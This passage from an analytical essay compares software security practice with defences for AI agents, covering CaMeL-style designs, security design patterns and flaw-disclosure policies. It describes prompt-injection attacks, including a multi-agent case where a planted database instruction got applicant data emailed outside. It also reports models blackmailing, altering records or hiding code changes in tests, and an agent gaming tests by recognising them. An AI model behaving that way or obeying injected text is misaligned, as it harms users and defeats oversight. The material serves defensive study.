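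The other reading, which is as old as the bypasses, is that each mitigation made attacks harder. In a 1998 message, Solar Designer acknowledged that attackers could bypass his patch, but said people should still use it and fix known overflows anyway. He argued that adapting an exploit to a protected system takes longer, so more administrators will notice the attack in time. der Mouse (1998), in *Re: Defeating Solar Designer non-executable stack patch*, made a similar point after reading about a new bypass, remarking on how elaborate it was. Failed attacks also help defenders. Cowan pointed out that StackGuard alerts the owner when someone tries to overflow a buffer, so the owner can find and fix the flaw.

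Exploits have become more complicated. In the mid-1990s an attacker could often take over a program with a single overflow that carried its own code. The six exploits from 2011 and 2012 had to leak an address and assemble an attack from existing code, and Calif needed two flaws and several techniques. But the mitigations did not always force attackers to find more flaws, since each of those six exploits used the same flaw for the leak and the takeover. These few published examples also had different targets, so they can't establish how the average effort needed for an attack has changed.

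Exploit prices are a more direct measure, though hard to interpret. TechFeed, summarising Apple's announcement, reports that the exploit chains behind commercial spyware for iPhones cost millions of dollars and are used against a small number of people. Apple also says that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone has ever succeeded. This is what we would expect if mitigations had made exploits too expensive for most attackers. However, the price also depends on how much governments will pay, and on Apple's other defences, such as its control over which apps people can install. To isolate the effect of one mitigation, a researcher would need prices for the same target before and after it was introduced, or rates of successful attack on similar devices with and without it.

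A mitigation hinders attackers for longer if they have to repeat the work of getting around it for every target. Return-oriented programming was difficult to invent, but by 2013 tools could generate such exploits automatically, so later attackers avoided much of the work. By contrast, attackers have to guess a randomised address again for each machine, unless a leak reveals it.

Blocking an AI agent's routes for sending data out resembles an exploit mitigation, because many attacks need to send data out. It doesn't stop an attack that works through actions the agent is allowed to take, such as changing a figure in a report it was asked to edit. If a single trick gets past the block on every copy of the agent, other attackers can reuse it with little effort once one of them has found it.

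## The case for designing a class of flaw out

Attackers got around canaries, hidden addresses and tagged memory because the flaw was still in the program and they could look for another way to exploit it. Designing out a class of flaw removes the flaw itself, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection, so nobody has to list its instances or their exploits. This is the strongest argument from software security for handling failures that cannot all be listed, because the protection covers every possible input. The protection works only if the design excludes the weakness everywhere and the weakness is the right one to exclude.

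### Eight principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) proposed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Lecturers still teach them, and Levchenko gave his students the original pages in *Principles* (2017).

| Principle | What it asks of a designer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | One short routine handles every login, so a reviewer can read all of it |
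| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | A new employee can open no files until someone grants access |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | A bank checks a customer's authority at each transfer as well as at login |
| Open design | Do not rely on a secret design | Anyone may read how a cipher works, because only the key is secret |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where possible | A safe-deposit box opens only with the customer's key and the bank's |
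| Least privilege | Grant only the permissions a task needs | A program that prints sales reports cannot change the sales data |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Each user has a private directory for temporary files |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the safe way the easy way | A sharing menu shows who will be able to read the file |

None of the eight design principles is specific to one attack, which is why they apply to so many. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses a request that its designers never imagined, because no rule permits it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which is closed to outsiders and open to insiders only in an emergency. Least privilege limits the damage whatever the cause, so the report printer cannot corrupt the sales data through a bug,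 an attack or a misunderstanding.

Fail-safe defaults also help when designers make mistakes. An error in a mechanism that grants permission will usually lock out someone who should have access, and that person will complain, whereas an error in a list of what to forbid will let someone in, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as lessons from experience because no complete method existed for building a large system without flaws. Testers had broken into many general-purpose systems, including some whose designers had made security a main aim. Saltzer and Schroeder traced the difficulty to the "negative quality" of the requirement. A designer has to show that no unauthorised action is possible, and a single forgotten path makes that false. The principle of complete mediation requires her to check every access, but she can follow it carefully and still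 miss one.

Following the principles also does not show that a system protects the right thing. Suppose a hospital checks every request for a medical record against a rule that lets all staff read all records. This is complete mediation, but it still lets a receptionist read a neighbour's psychiatric notes.

### Languages and interfaces

A compiler reads every line of a program, so a rule in the language applies everywhere without anyone having to remember it. Java's check on array boundaries works this way. Rust takes the same approach to pointers to memory already freed. Each value in Rust has one owner, the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope, and the compiler rejects any reference that could outlast the value. Suppose a function returns a pointer to a list that disappears when the function ends. A C compiler may accept this, and the program will later read whatever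 now occupies that memory, but a Rust compiler refuses to build the program. The check happens before the program runs, so it does not slow the program down.

Rust lets programmers mark a block of code `unsafe` when they need to control hardware directly or call a library written in C. Inside the block they can follow pointers that the compiler has not checked, and a mistake there can corrupt memory that the rest of the program uses. Rust's memory-safety guarantee then depends on the marked lines, the libraries they call and the compiler itself. That is weaker than having no memory-safety flaws at all, but reviewers can search for the word `unsafe` and concentrate on what they find.

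Interfaces can also help design out a class of flaw on the web. Cross-site scripting usually happens because a program gives the browser a visitor's text and the browser treats part of it as a script. When a website turns on a browser feature called Trusted Types, the functions that carry this risk reject ordinary text. They accept only values of a special type, which only a few designated functions can create after cleaning or checking the text. A programmer who passes a visitor's comment straight to a risky function gets an error instead of creating a vulnerability.

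Giving checked text its own type closes a gap that parameterised queries leave open. A database that supports parameterised queries still accepts a query built by joining text, whereas a function that requires the checked type rejects one built from unchecked text. But somebody still has to write the functions that do the checking. If a hurried programmer writes one that returns its input unchanged, unsafe values will be given the right type and accepted.

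### What the proof of seL4 covers

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Programs need a capability to use anything, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. In 2009 Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues announced a proof, checked by computer, that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows.

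The proof excludes every behaviour outside the specification, including buffer overflows and behaviour caused by kinds of coding mistake that nobody has named. Working by class normally requires a complete list of classes, but for mistakes in the kernel's code, the proof requires a specification instead.

In their 2009 proof, Klein and colleagues also assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code all worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C code. The proof still depends on the hardware, so a processor that leaks secrets through the timing of its operations can undermine a kernel with no coding mistakes. The proof also does not cover the programs that run on seL4. A web application there can still have an SQL injection flaw, although the kernel will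 confine the damage to whatever that application's capabilities allow. And if the specification permits something its users would not want, the code can do it and still satisfy the proof.

The work took about 20 person-years, including time spent on the tools, even though the program was much smaller than a web browser. The obstacle with a language model is different, because nobody can write down exactly what it should do with an arbitrary email. Designers who want guarantees for AI agents have therefore built those guarantees into the ordinary software around the model.

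### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is the best-known design of this kind. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes it. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and another read untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years and that CaMeL was the exception.

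*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the system with an example like this one. A user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him a meeting is at three.

1. The privileged model, which does the planning, sees the user's request and a description of the available tools. It does not see the chat.
2. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

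```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", messages)
send_message(address, "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the chat messages under the name `messages`.
4. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools.
5. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address came from the chat, so it has an untrusted source, and anything the program makes from the address inherits that label.
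6. Before each tool runs, a policy inspects the labels on the values it is about to receive, and allows or refuses the call. TechSpot notes that the system can also ask the user to confirm.

Suppose an attacker writes in the chat that the assistant should forward all the user's files. This message may completely mislead the quarantined model, but the model can only return a value for `address`. The program has no line that forwards files, and nothing in the chat can add one. This holds for every wording of the attack, just as a parameterised query prevents SQL injection for every input string.

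The attacker can still supply a false address for Bob. The plan stays the same, but the message goes to the attacker. The labels are meant for this kind of attack, since they let a policy refuse to send anything to an address from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address comes from the same chat, so that policy would also block the legitimate task, or at least interrupt the user with a question.

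Untrusted data can also choose between branches that the plan already contains. If a user tells an agent to pay any overdue invoice, a forged invoice can trigger a payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explicitly allows this in its definition of control-flow integrity for agents, a term adapted from the defence that checks where a program jumps. An agent has control-flow integrity if every action follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select a path through the plan but cannot create a new one.

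### What the defence costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Agents with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for agents without a defence. This drop of seven percentage points is fairly small, given that CaMeL provides a guarantee about the plan.

In a later, less encouraging rerun, Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no attacks. It completed 49. In 22 other tasks, the policies allowed the plan but the plan did not do what the user wanted, a problem the researchers expect stronger models to reduce. In another 17, both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it blocked the plan. Because there were no attacks, the policies blocked legitimate work in at least 18% of the tasks. The two studies used different models, so the difference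 between 77% and 51% can't be attributed to any one cause, but a better model will not necessarily help when a policy forbids what the user asked for.

The guarantee also has gaps. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection if the user pastes in an attacker's text. Its labels can also miss information that a program reveals by not doing something. For example, a program might set a public note to "no" and change it to "yes" only if a private file mentions an illness. If the file doesn't mention one, the second line never runs and the note gets no private label, but the note still reveals that the file mentions no illness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of information flow in agents, identifies a leak of this kind in CaMeL. It describes a one-bit leak as unremarkable, since most such systems tolerate that much. The privileged model writes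 the program, so an attacker can't add such a branch but may be able to exploit an existing one.

### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly build systems in which one agent gives tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

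The first agent, which coordinated the others, asked the second to read the database. Neither of them changed its plan. The coordinator then wrote an instruction for the third agent, which could send messages, and inserted the summary into it:

```
notification_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie: {summary}")
```

The third agent treated the whole text as its user's request. Its privileged model read the planted instruction, added a step to its plan, and emailed the applicants' data to the outside address. Each agent had followed a plan based on input it treated as trusted, but the system had obeyed the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They argue that it is nearly unavoidable in such systems if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can be asked to use any of their tools and pass on the results.

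A programmer who joins a customer's text to a database command makes the same mistake of mixing data with instructions, and the similar repair is to keep the two separate. In the researchers' version, multi-CaMeL, the coordinator sends its instruction through one channel and the summary through another, so the next agent's privileged model never reads the summary.

On a benchmark that the researchers adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately therefore stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, but the gap can still be exploited, as it was in the Slack attack. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

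### Six patterns and what they give up

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text from directing an agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, and three of its authors also worked on CaMeL. All six follow the same rule: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

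| Pattern | How it works | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any request the developers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | An agent that decides its next step from what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that do not divide into separate documents |
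| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted values by name, without seeing them | Plans that depend on understanding the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program in advance, as in CaMeL | An agent that looks at its results and tries again |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Replies that take account of everything the user wrote |

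The paper's example of an assistant that organises a user's files shows how the choices differ. With a shell, the assistant can do almost any task, but instructions hidden in any file it reads may take control of it. If it has to commit to its commands in advance, it might choose only `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. An injected instruction could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Under map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is, say, a tax document. An instruction injected into a file can still get that file put in the wrong folder, but it cannot affect how the assistant treats any other file.

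The loss is greatest for the kinds of agent that people value most. A programming agent normally reads documentation and other people's code, any of which may contain an attacker's instructions. The safest design in the paper gives the agent only a formal description of the functions it can call, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. This would probably keep out attacks, along with the explanations and worked examples that a programmer would want to read.

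In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded that developers could secure agents for particular applications, but could not secure general-purpose agents with the language models then available. Models have improved a great deal since, but the argument doesn't depend much on their capability, because a more capable model that usually ignores an attacker's instructions still isn't guaranteed to ignore them every time.

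### Checking the whole plan

A CaMeL policy looks at one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task. Consider an agent that helps a security team and can isolate a computer, which means cutting it off from the network. The team might want these two rules:

Always (isolate computer ⇒ approval already given)

Always (ticket opened ⇒ eventually ticket closed)

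Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks such rules before the agent acts. It converts the agent's plan into a diagram of every state the plan could pass through, and a standard verification tool searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the privileged model and asks for a new plan. Loops in the plan make the diagram approximate, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

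In a test with seven unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this because they chose rules that CaMeL could not express. Another test is more relevant to AI failures in general because it had no attacker. A hurried user told the agent to skip the approval and isolate a computer that a colleague had mentioned over the phone. The model wrote a plan to do so, and CaMeLoT's rule blocked it without anyone having to decide whether the user or the model was at fault.

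Nikolaou and colleagues point out that a plan can satisfy every security rule and still not do what the user wanted. They try to address this by having a model turn the user's request into requirements, such as "update the password only after checking the transactions", which ordinary software then converts into logic. The software rejects requirements that refer to nonexistent tools, but it can't detect those that misstate what the user meant, so the specification still depends partly on the model's interpretation of the request.

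### A partial version in Chrome

Google has applied some of these ideas to the AI agent in its widely used Chrome browser. The agent's security design, which Google described in December 2025, includes a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, partly inspired by the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about each action the agent proposes, and vetoes actions that do not fit the user's goal. Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task.

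However, the main planning model still reads web pages, and Google describes it as "inherently vulnerable" to instructions hidden in them. This is a sensible compromise for a browser, since an agent often has to read a page before it can choose which button to press. But it gives up CaMeL's central guarantee, because an attacker can change the plan in Chrome and the defence relies on a second model, the critic, to detect the change. Keeping the web page away from the critic makes it harder to deceive, but it can still misjudge whether an action suits the user's goal.

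### Correct flow, wrong answer

All these agent designs control which actions can happen and where data can go, but they do not make the model's judgements correct. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a system that ranks job applicants. A quarantined model reads each CV and returns the applicant's years of experience. An instruction hidden in a CV can make it return 20 when the answer is 2. The value has the right type and label, and the program uses it as planned.

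An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete duplicate photographs, and the model decides that two different pictures of a child are the same. The user authorised the deletion, the plan contains it, and the photographs come from a trusted source. An interface can separate commands from data by type because they have different roles, but no interface can separate correct answers from wrong ones that way, because both have the same role.

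A designer can still limit how much depends on each judgement. Each mistake by the map-reduce file assistant puts only one file at risk, and the photograph agent could move pictures to a folder from which the user can recover them. Both designs apply least privilege, and they work whether the model was deceived or made its own mistake. But they require the designer to know in advance which actions the task needs, which is feasible for sorting tax documents and much harder for an agent whose user may ask for anything.

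## The case that the model fails for general-purpose AI

Parameterised queries, memory-safe languages and restricted plans all work because a designer knows what the program is supposed to do. People give a general-purpose assistant tasks that its developers never considered, and much of its behaviour comes from training rather than from written code. Five arguments against borrowing from software security start from these differences, and each has a reply, though some are much better than others.

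### One channel for instructions and data

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers against treating prompt injection as another kind of SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, grants that the two look alike. A recruiter's software might ask a model to score a CV, and the candidate might hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. As in SQL injection, the system treats data the candidate supplied as an instruction.

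A database already handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can keep them separate. A language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can train the model to favour the recruiter's text, or mark the CV as data, but the model itself does not enforce the distinction. David C thinks a complete fix may never exist. Microsoft (2025) traces the problem to the feature that makes these models useful, users' ability to set a task in ordinary language while the program is running. An attacker who gets text into the prompt can do the same.

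Next-token prediction doesn't prove that a model will obey the hidden line, but it offers no guarantee that the model will ignore it either.

David C would rather describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classical case in a slightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare's staff had allowed it to write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

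The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using. A check for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and the directory held other sensitive ones. Hardy's solution was the capability, the unforgeable ticket that seL4 also uses. The compiler gets one ticket for the statistics file, and the customer gives it another for the debugging output. A customer who has no ticket for the billing file therefore can't make the compiler overwrite it.

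An email assistant that acts for its owner while reading a stranger's message is in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. Tymshare's programmers could attach the right permission to each write because separate parts of the compiler wrote the statistics and the debugging output. When a language model decides to send an email, its output doesn't reliably show whether the owner's request or the stranger's message prompted the decision.

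The best reply comes from David C himself, who recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, whatever the model decides, and points to CaMeL as an early design of this kind. He also likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The rule reduces the attack surface and doesn't require a boundary inside the model.

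However, the rule also prevents useful work. An assistant with a stranger's privileges cannot check its owner's calendar before answering a request for a meeting. David C accepts that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

### What an assistant's flaws would violate

In software security, recognising a flaw first requires a policy. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability in its reference page *Vulnerability* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The CVE programme's narrower definition, which appears in NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, requires a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited.

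Under either definition, wiley's trick exposes a vulnerability, since he clearly shouldn't see other people's items. It is much less clear what an assistant violates when it flatters a user, oversimplifies a medical question or takes sides in a family quarrel. If nobody has decided what the assistant should do, an analyst can't identify its mistake, let alone classify it.

Companies face this question when they run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these, 96 (36%) had no channel for reports and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers counted how often the policies placed each type of problem in or out of scope. Some of the results were:

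| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Faulty authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors agree on reports about who may read or change something, but disagree on reports about what a model may tell a user. Seven vendors excluded problems because they considered the behaviour expected, and eight because they saw too little demonstrable impact. Google rejected jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because they aren't separate flaws that developers can fix directly.

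These counts are small, and a company may regard hallucinations as failures without wanting to pay a bounty for each report. Google's AI bounty programme from October 2025, for example, excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but Google still encourages people to report them (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). The study therefore shows that vendors lack a shared definition of an AI flaw, but not that it would be impossible to write one.

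Two papers have tried to define what counts as a flaw in an AI system. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes that a flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside a model's documented intent and scope. It recognises that a single error is often not enough to justify a report. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so reporting one missed email is of little use, but a simple method for getting emails past the filter is worth reporting. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting system that accepts problems with or without an attacker. It compares 12 existing systems and finds that their scopes and classifications are inconsistent. Its definition of a flaw covers safety and other undesirable effects as well as security, but still requires the behaviour to violate an explicit or implicit policy.

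OpenAI has published such a policy, a specification of how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested it with requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The researchers collected answers from five OpenAI models and asked three models, each from a different company, whether the answers complied with the specification.

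Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges read the same principles differently. The judges faulted all five OpenAI models in 0.7% of scenarios where the models' answers differed little, and in 9.7% of those where they differed most. Zhang and colleagues examined cases of this kind and found principles that contradicted each other or allowed several readings.

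The researchers designed these requests to be difficult and used language models as judges, so the figures don't describe everyday use. Even in a random sample of the requests, all five models passed 76% of the time, so an incomplete specification can still settle many cases.

One can also define some flaws without a complete specification. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which an outsider uses text to take control of a user's agent, if they work at least half the time. An attack that succeeds one time in ten does not qualify, although an attacker who tried it on a thousand people could expect about a hundred successes. The bounty also covers other harmful actions by an agent if the harm is plausible and material.

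This bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI offers $50,000 in a private programme for a universal jailbreak that defeats its predefined biosafety challenge. Jailbreaking therefore becomes a reportable flaw once somebody has written down the unacceptable result, which a company can do only for harms it can name in advance.

### Harm without a broken rule

An assistant can also contribute to harm while doing what its developer allows. A stalker might ask it where a holiday photograph was taken and get the correct answer. A pharmacist might stop checking its dose calculations after seeing hundreds of correct ones, and then miss an ordinary error. If many landlords ask it for advice on rents, tenants who have never used it might pay more. None of these people attacks the system or crosses a trust boundary, which is a line where a system must check requests because the two sides have different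 levels of trust.

Piao and colleagues compared the vendors' policies with 320 reported incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news reports, so it may overrepresent cases of misinformation and underrepresent attacks that companies quietly fixed. A toxic answer may also break the developer's own rules, so the 41% does not measure harm from permitted use. Still, the comparison suggests that vendors do not treat much of the publicly reported harm as security flaws.

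Vendors sometimes deliberately exclude harmful uses from their bug bounties. Google (2023) ruled out reports of anything harmful that people could already do with other tools, such as finding a vulnerability in open-source software or getting an answer that was already online. This makes sense for a bounty, because there is no particular bug to fix. But an assistant could make the same harm quicker and easier for many more people, and the exclusion doesn't account for that.

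Companies can also describe a flaw as misuse. Microsoft includes EchoLeak, a prompt injection technique from 2025, among cases in which AI tools had not "failed" in the conventional sense. But EchoLeak has a CVE identifier and a fix, so it counts as an ordinary vulnerability and is a poor example of harm from permitted use.

A defender of the software model can reply that software security was never meant to prevent harm of this kind. A bank's website can check a customer's password and encrypt her session, then correctly carry out a payment that a swindler has talked her into. Piao and colleagues make a similar comparison with spell-checkers, noting that nobody expects their makers to prevent them from correcting the spelling in abusive messages. On this view, harm from permitted use is outside the model's scope, so it isn't evidence against the model within that scope. The reply is fair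 when the goal is to secure an agent, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped to manage AI failures in general.

Some of the vulnerability-class model's methods still help against deliberate misuse. All the actions of the accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity fitted ATT&CK's categories, so a developer can watch for those attack techniques even when the AI is working as intended. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors monitor usage and give people a dedicated way to report safety problems. Usage monitoring would probably miss the pharmacist and the landlords, since nothing they type would look unusual.

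### Repairing behaviour that a model has learned

When a programmer replaces string concatenation with a parameterised query, she can tell which inputs the repair covers. A developer usually repairs an AI model's behaviour by training it further and testing it again. If the model stops misbehaving in the tests, it may have learned a general rule or only how to handle situations like those tested.

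Anthropic placed leading models in test scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, and found that they sometimes took harmful actions, which it called agentic misalignment. Training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to these tests made it behave better in them, but not in separate automated audits that the training had not targeted. Anthropic considers this kind of repair risky because the original tests no longer reveal a problem that is still there.

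Training on principles carried over better to new situations. Anthropic used documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values it wants the model to have, and fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Both improved the model's behaviour in situations the training material didn't cover. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* concludes that teaching principles can work better than giving only examples of good behaviour, and that doing both seems to work best.

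In another experiment, Anthropic taught models different specifications of the values behind a set of cheese preferences, then trained them all on identical examples of those preferences. Each model applied the values from its own specification to unfamiliar subjects such as art and transport. Anthropic calls this a toy demonstration, but it shows that stated reasons can affect what a model learns from the same examples, which suggests why explanations help.

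These results are good evidence against the claim that each repair fixes only one case. A developer who teaches a model reasons may be able to repair something like a class, but she can't inspect where that class ends. She knows that parameterised queries don't protect table names and can check those separately, whereas she finds out what a repair to a trained model missed when a test or a user exposes it.

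The later history of the blackmail tests illustrates the difficulty. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment tests, and that Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved. Anthropic's follow-up work describes four kinds of failure in simulated deployments, including cases where an agent altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The researchers looked for settings where a failure would do damage, so they did not measure how often such failures happen in normal use. The new failures also don't prove that the earlier repair was narrow, because blackmail and hiding a code change may have different causes. A software analyst could usually tell whether two failures share a cause by comparing the faulty pieces of code, but a model's developer has no such code to compare.

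A limit outside the model avoids this uncertainty. An agent without permission to change the records cannot alter them, whatever its training taught it.

### An agent that searches for a way through

A buffer overflow may sit in a program for years without causing trouble, because an attacker usually has to find it and work out how to use it. An AI agent does some of this searching itself whenever it looks for a way to complete a task. It already has valid permissions, and it may find a route that its developer never considered.

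Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a program pass its tests and forbids it to edit the tests. The developer expects the agent to correct the program. The agent could instead change the setting that selects which tests run, or make the program recognise the tests and return the expected answers. To do either, it needs only a goal and a way to tell whether it is getting closer, not an attacker or a wish to deceive anyone.

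Searching also makes completeness uncertainty more serious. If a developer has blocked 99 of the 100 routes to a goal, an agent that picks one route at random and then gives up has a 1% chance of choosing the open one, but an agent that tries the routes one after another will find it, after about 50 attempts on average. An assessor who leaves out the open route because it is only one of a hundred will greatly underestimate the risk from the persistent agent.

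Some cases already show parts of this behaviour. In the Mexican intrusion that Dragos investigated, the AI found an industrial network unprompted, but a human intruder was using it, so the case is weak evidence about agents doing legitimate tasks. Anthropic's simulated deployments are more relevant because they involve failures by the agent itself, but simulations cannot establish how often agents fail this way in real deployments.

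Fail-safe defaults only partly solve this problem, because they leave the agent fewer routes to search, but some of those may still be harmful. A developer who lists forbidden routes has to think of all 100. If she gives the agent access only to the program's source files and runs the tests on a separate machine, she blocks changes to the test settings without having to anticipate them. The agent can still write a program that recognises the tests, because that requires only the access it needs for its job.

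An agent's search for a way around its restrictions can also expose it. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine a prompt injection, and advises developers to log failed calls to tools and other services. An agent that repeatedly tries blocked routes would leave similar records, giving its owner many chances to notice. But the agent must be unable to alter the logs or its permissions, which is hard to ensure when it has a shell.

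### What remains of the five approaches

The arguments affect the five approaches differently:

| Argument | What it weakens | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt has no boundary between instructions and data | Removal by construction inside the model | Attack surface reduction, and removal by construction in the software around the model |
| A general assistant has no full specification | Cataloguing weaknesses, and removal by construction for harms nobody has defined | Attack surface reduction, and cataloguing observed actions |
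| Permitted use can cause harm | Cataloguing weaknesses, exploit mitigation and removal by construction | Cataloguing the methods of deliberate misusers, and removing features whose loss users can accept |
| A repair to learned behaviour has unknown limits | Cataloguing weaknesses as a guide to repair, and mitigations that rely on training | Attack surface reduction, and mitigations or designs outside the model |
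| A capable agent searches for routes | Both kinds of catalogue, and mitigations that block only some routes | Attack surface reduction and removal by construction, if the agent cannot change the limits |

Attack surface reduction transfers best to general-purpose AI because a developer can remove a tool or permission without knowing why the model might misuse it. Its main difficulty is that the user may need the permission that makes the harm possible. Cataloguing weaknesses transfers worst, because an entry for the model's own behaviour may, like CWE-1427, describe a problem that developers have no reliable way to fix.

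## Do failures fall into a stable set of classes?

Defenders who work by class assume that most new failures will belong to classes they already know. Software security has long enough records to check this. A single year now adds about three times as many vulnerabilities as MITRE had on file in total in 2005. Since then, MITRE's list of weakness types has roughly tripled. The number of vulnerabilities has therefore grown much faster than the number of classes, but a list that grows slowly can still be missing an important class.

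### How CWE grew

CWE (2019) gives 808 weaknesses for Version 3.4, and MITRE's later release notes continue the count:

| Date | Version | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | PLOVER, the forerunner of CWE | 290 types |
| March 2006 | First draft | Almost 500 |
| December 2006 | Fifth draft | Over 600 |
| September 2019 | 3.4 | 808 |
| April 2025 | 4.17 | 943 |
| April 2026 | 4.20 | 944 |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | 956 |

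Much of the growth since 2019 probably came from a wider scope. In February 2020 MITRE added hardware to a catalogue that had covered only software. The list gained 148 weaknesses between September 2019 and October 2026, 108 of them by Version 4.3, when the total reached 916. CWE's notes for that version describe 20 of its 26 new weaknesses as hardware flaws.

Some later additions are old problems that nobody had written up. One of the three new entries in Version 4.17 covers products that rely on HTTP, which sends web pages unencrypted, instead of HTTPS. Developers had been making that mistake for about thirty years.

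The total also depends on how finely the editors divide weaknesses. The mistake in the calculator that runs a visitor's text as code appears in CWE at four levels of detail, so it accounts for four entries. Editors can also revise many entries without changing the total, as in April 2026, when MITRE made major changes to 128 and added no weaknesses. In October it added 16 and retired three, which should have left 957 weaknesses, but it reports 956.

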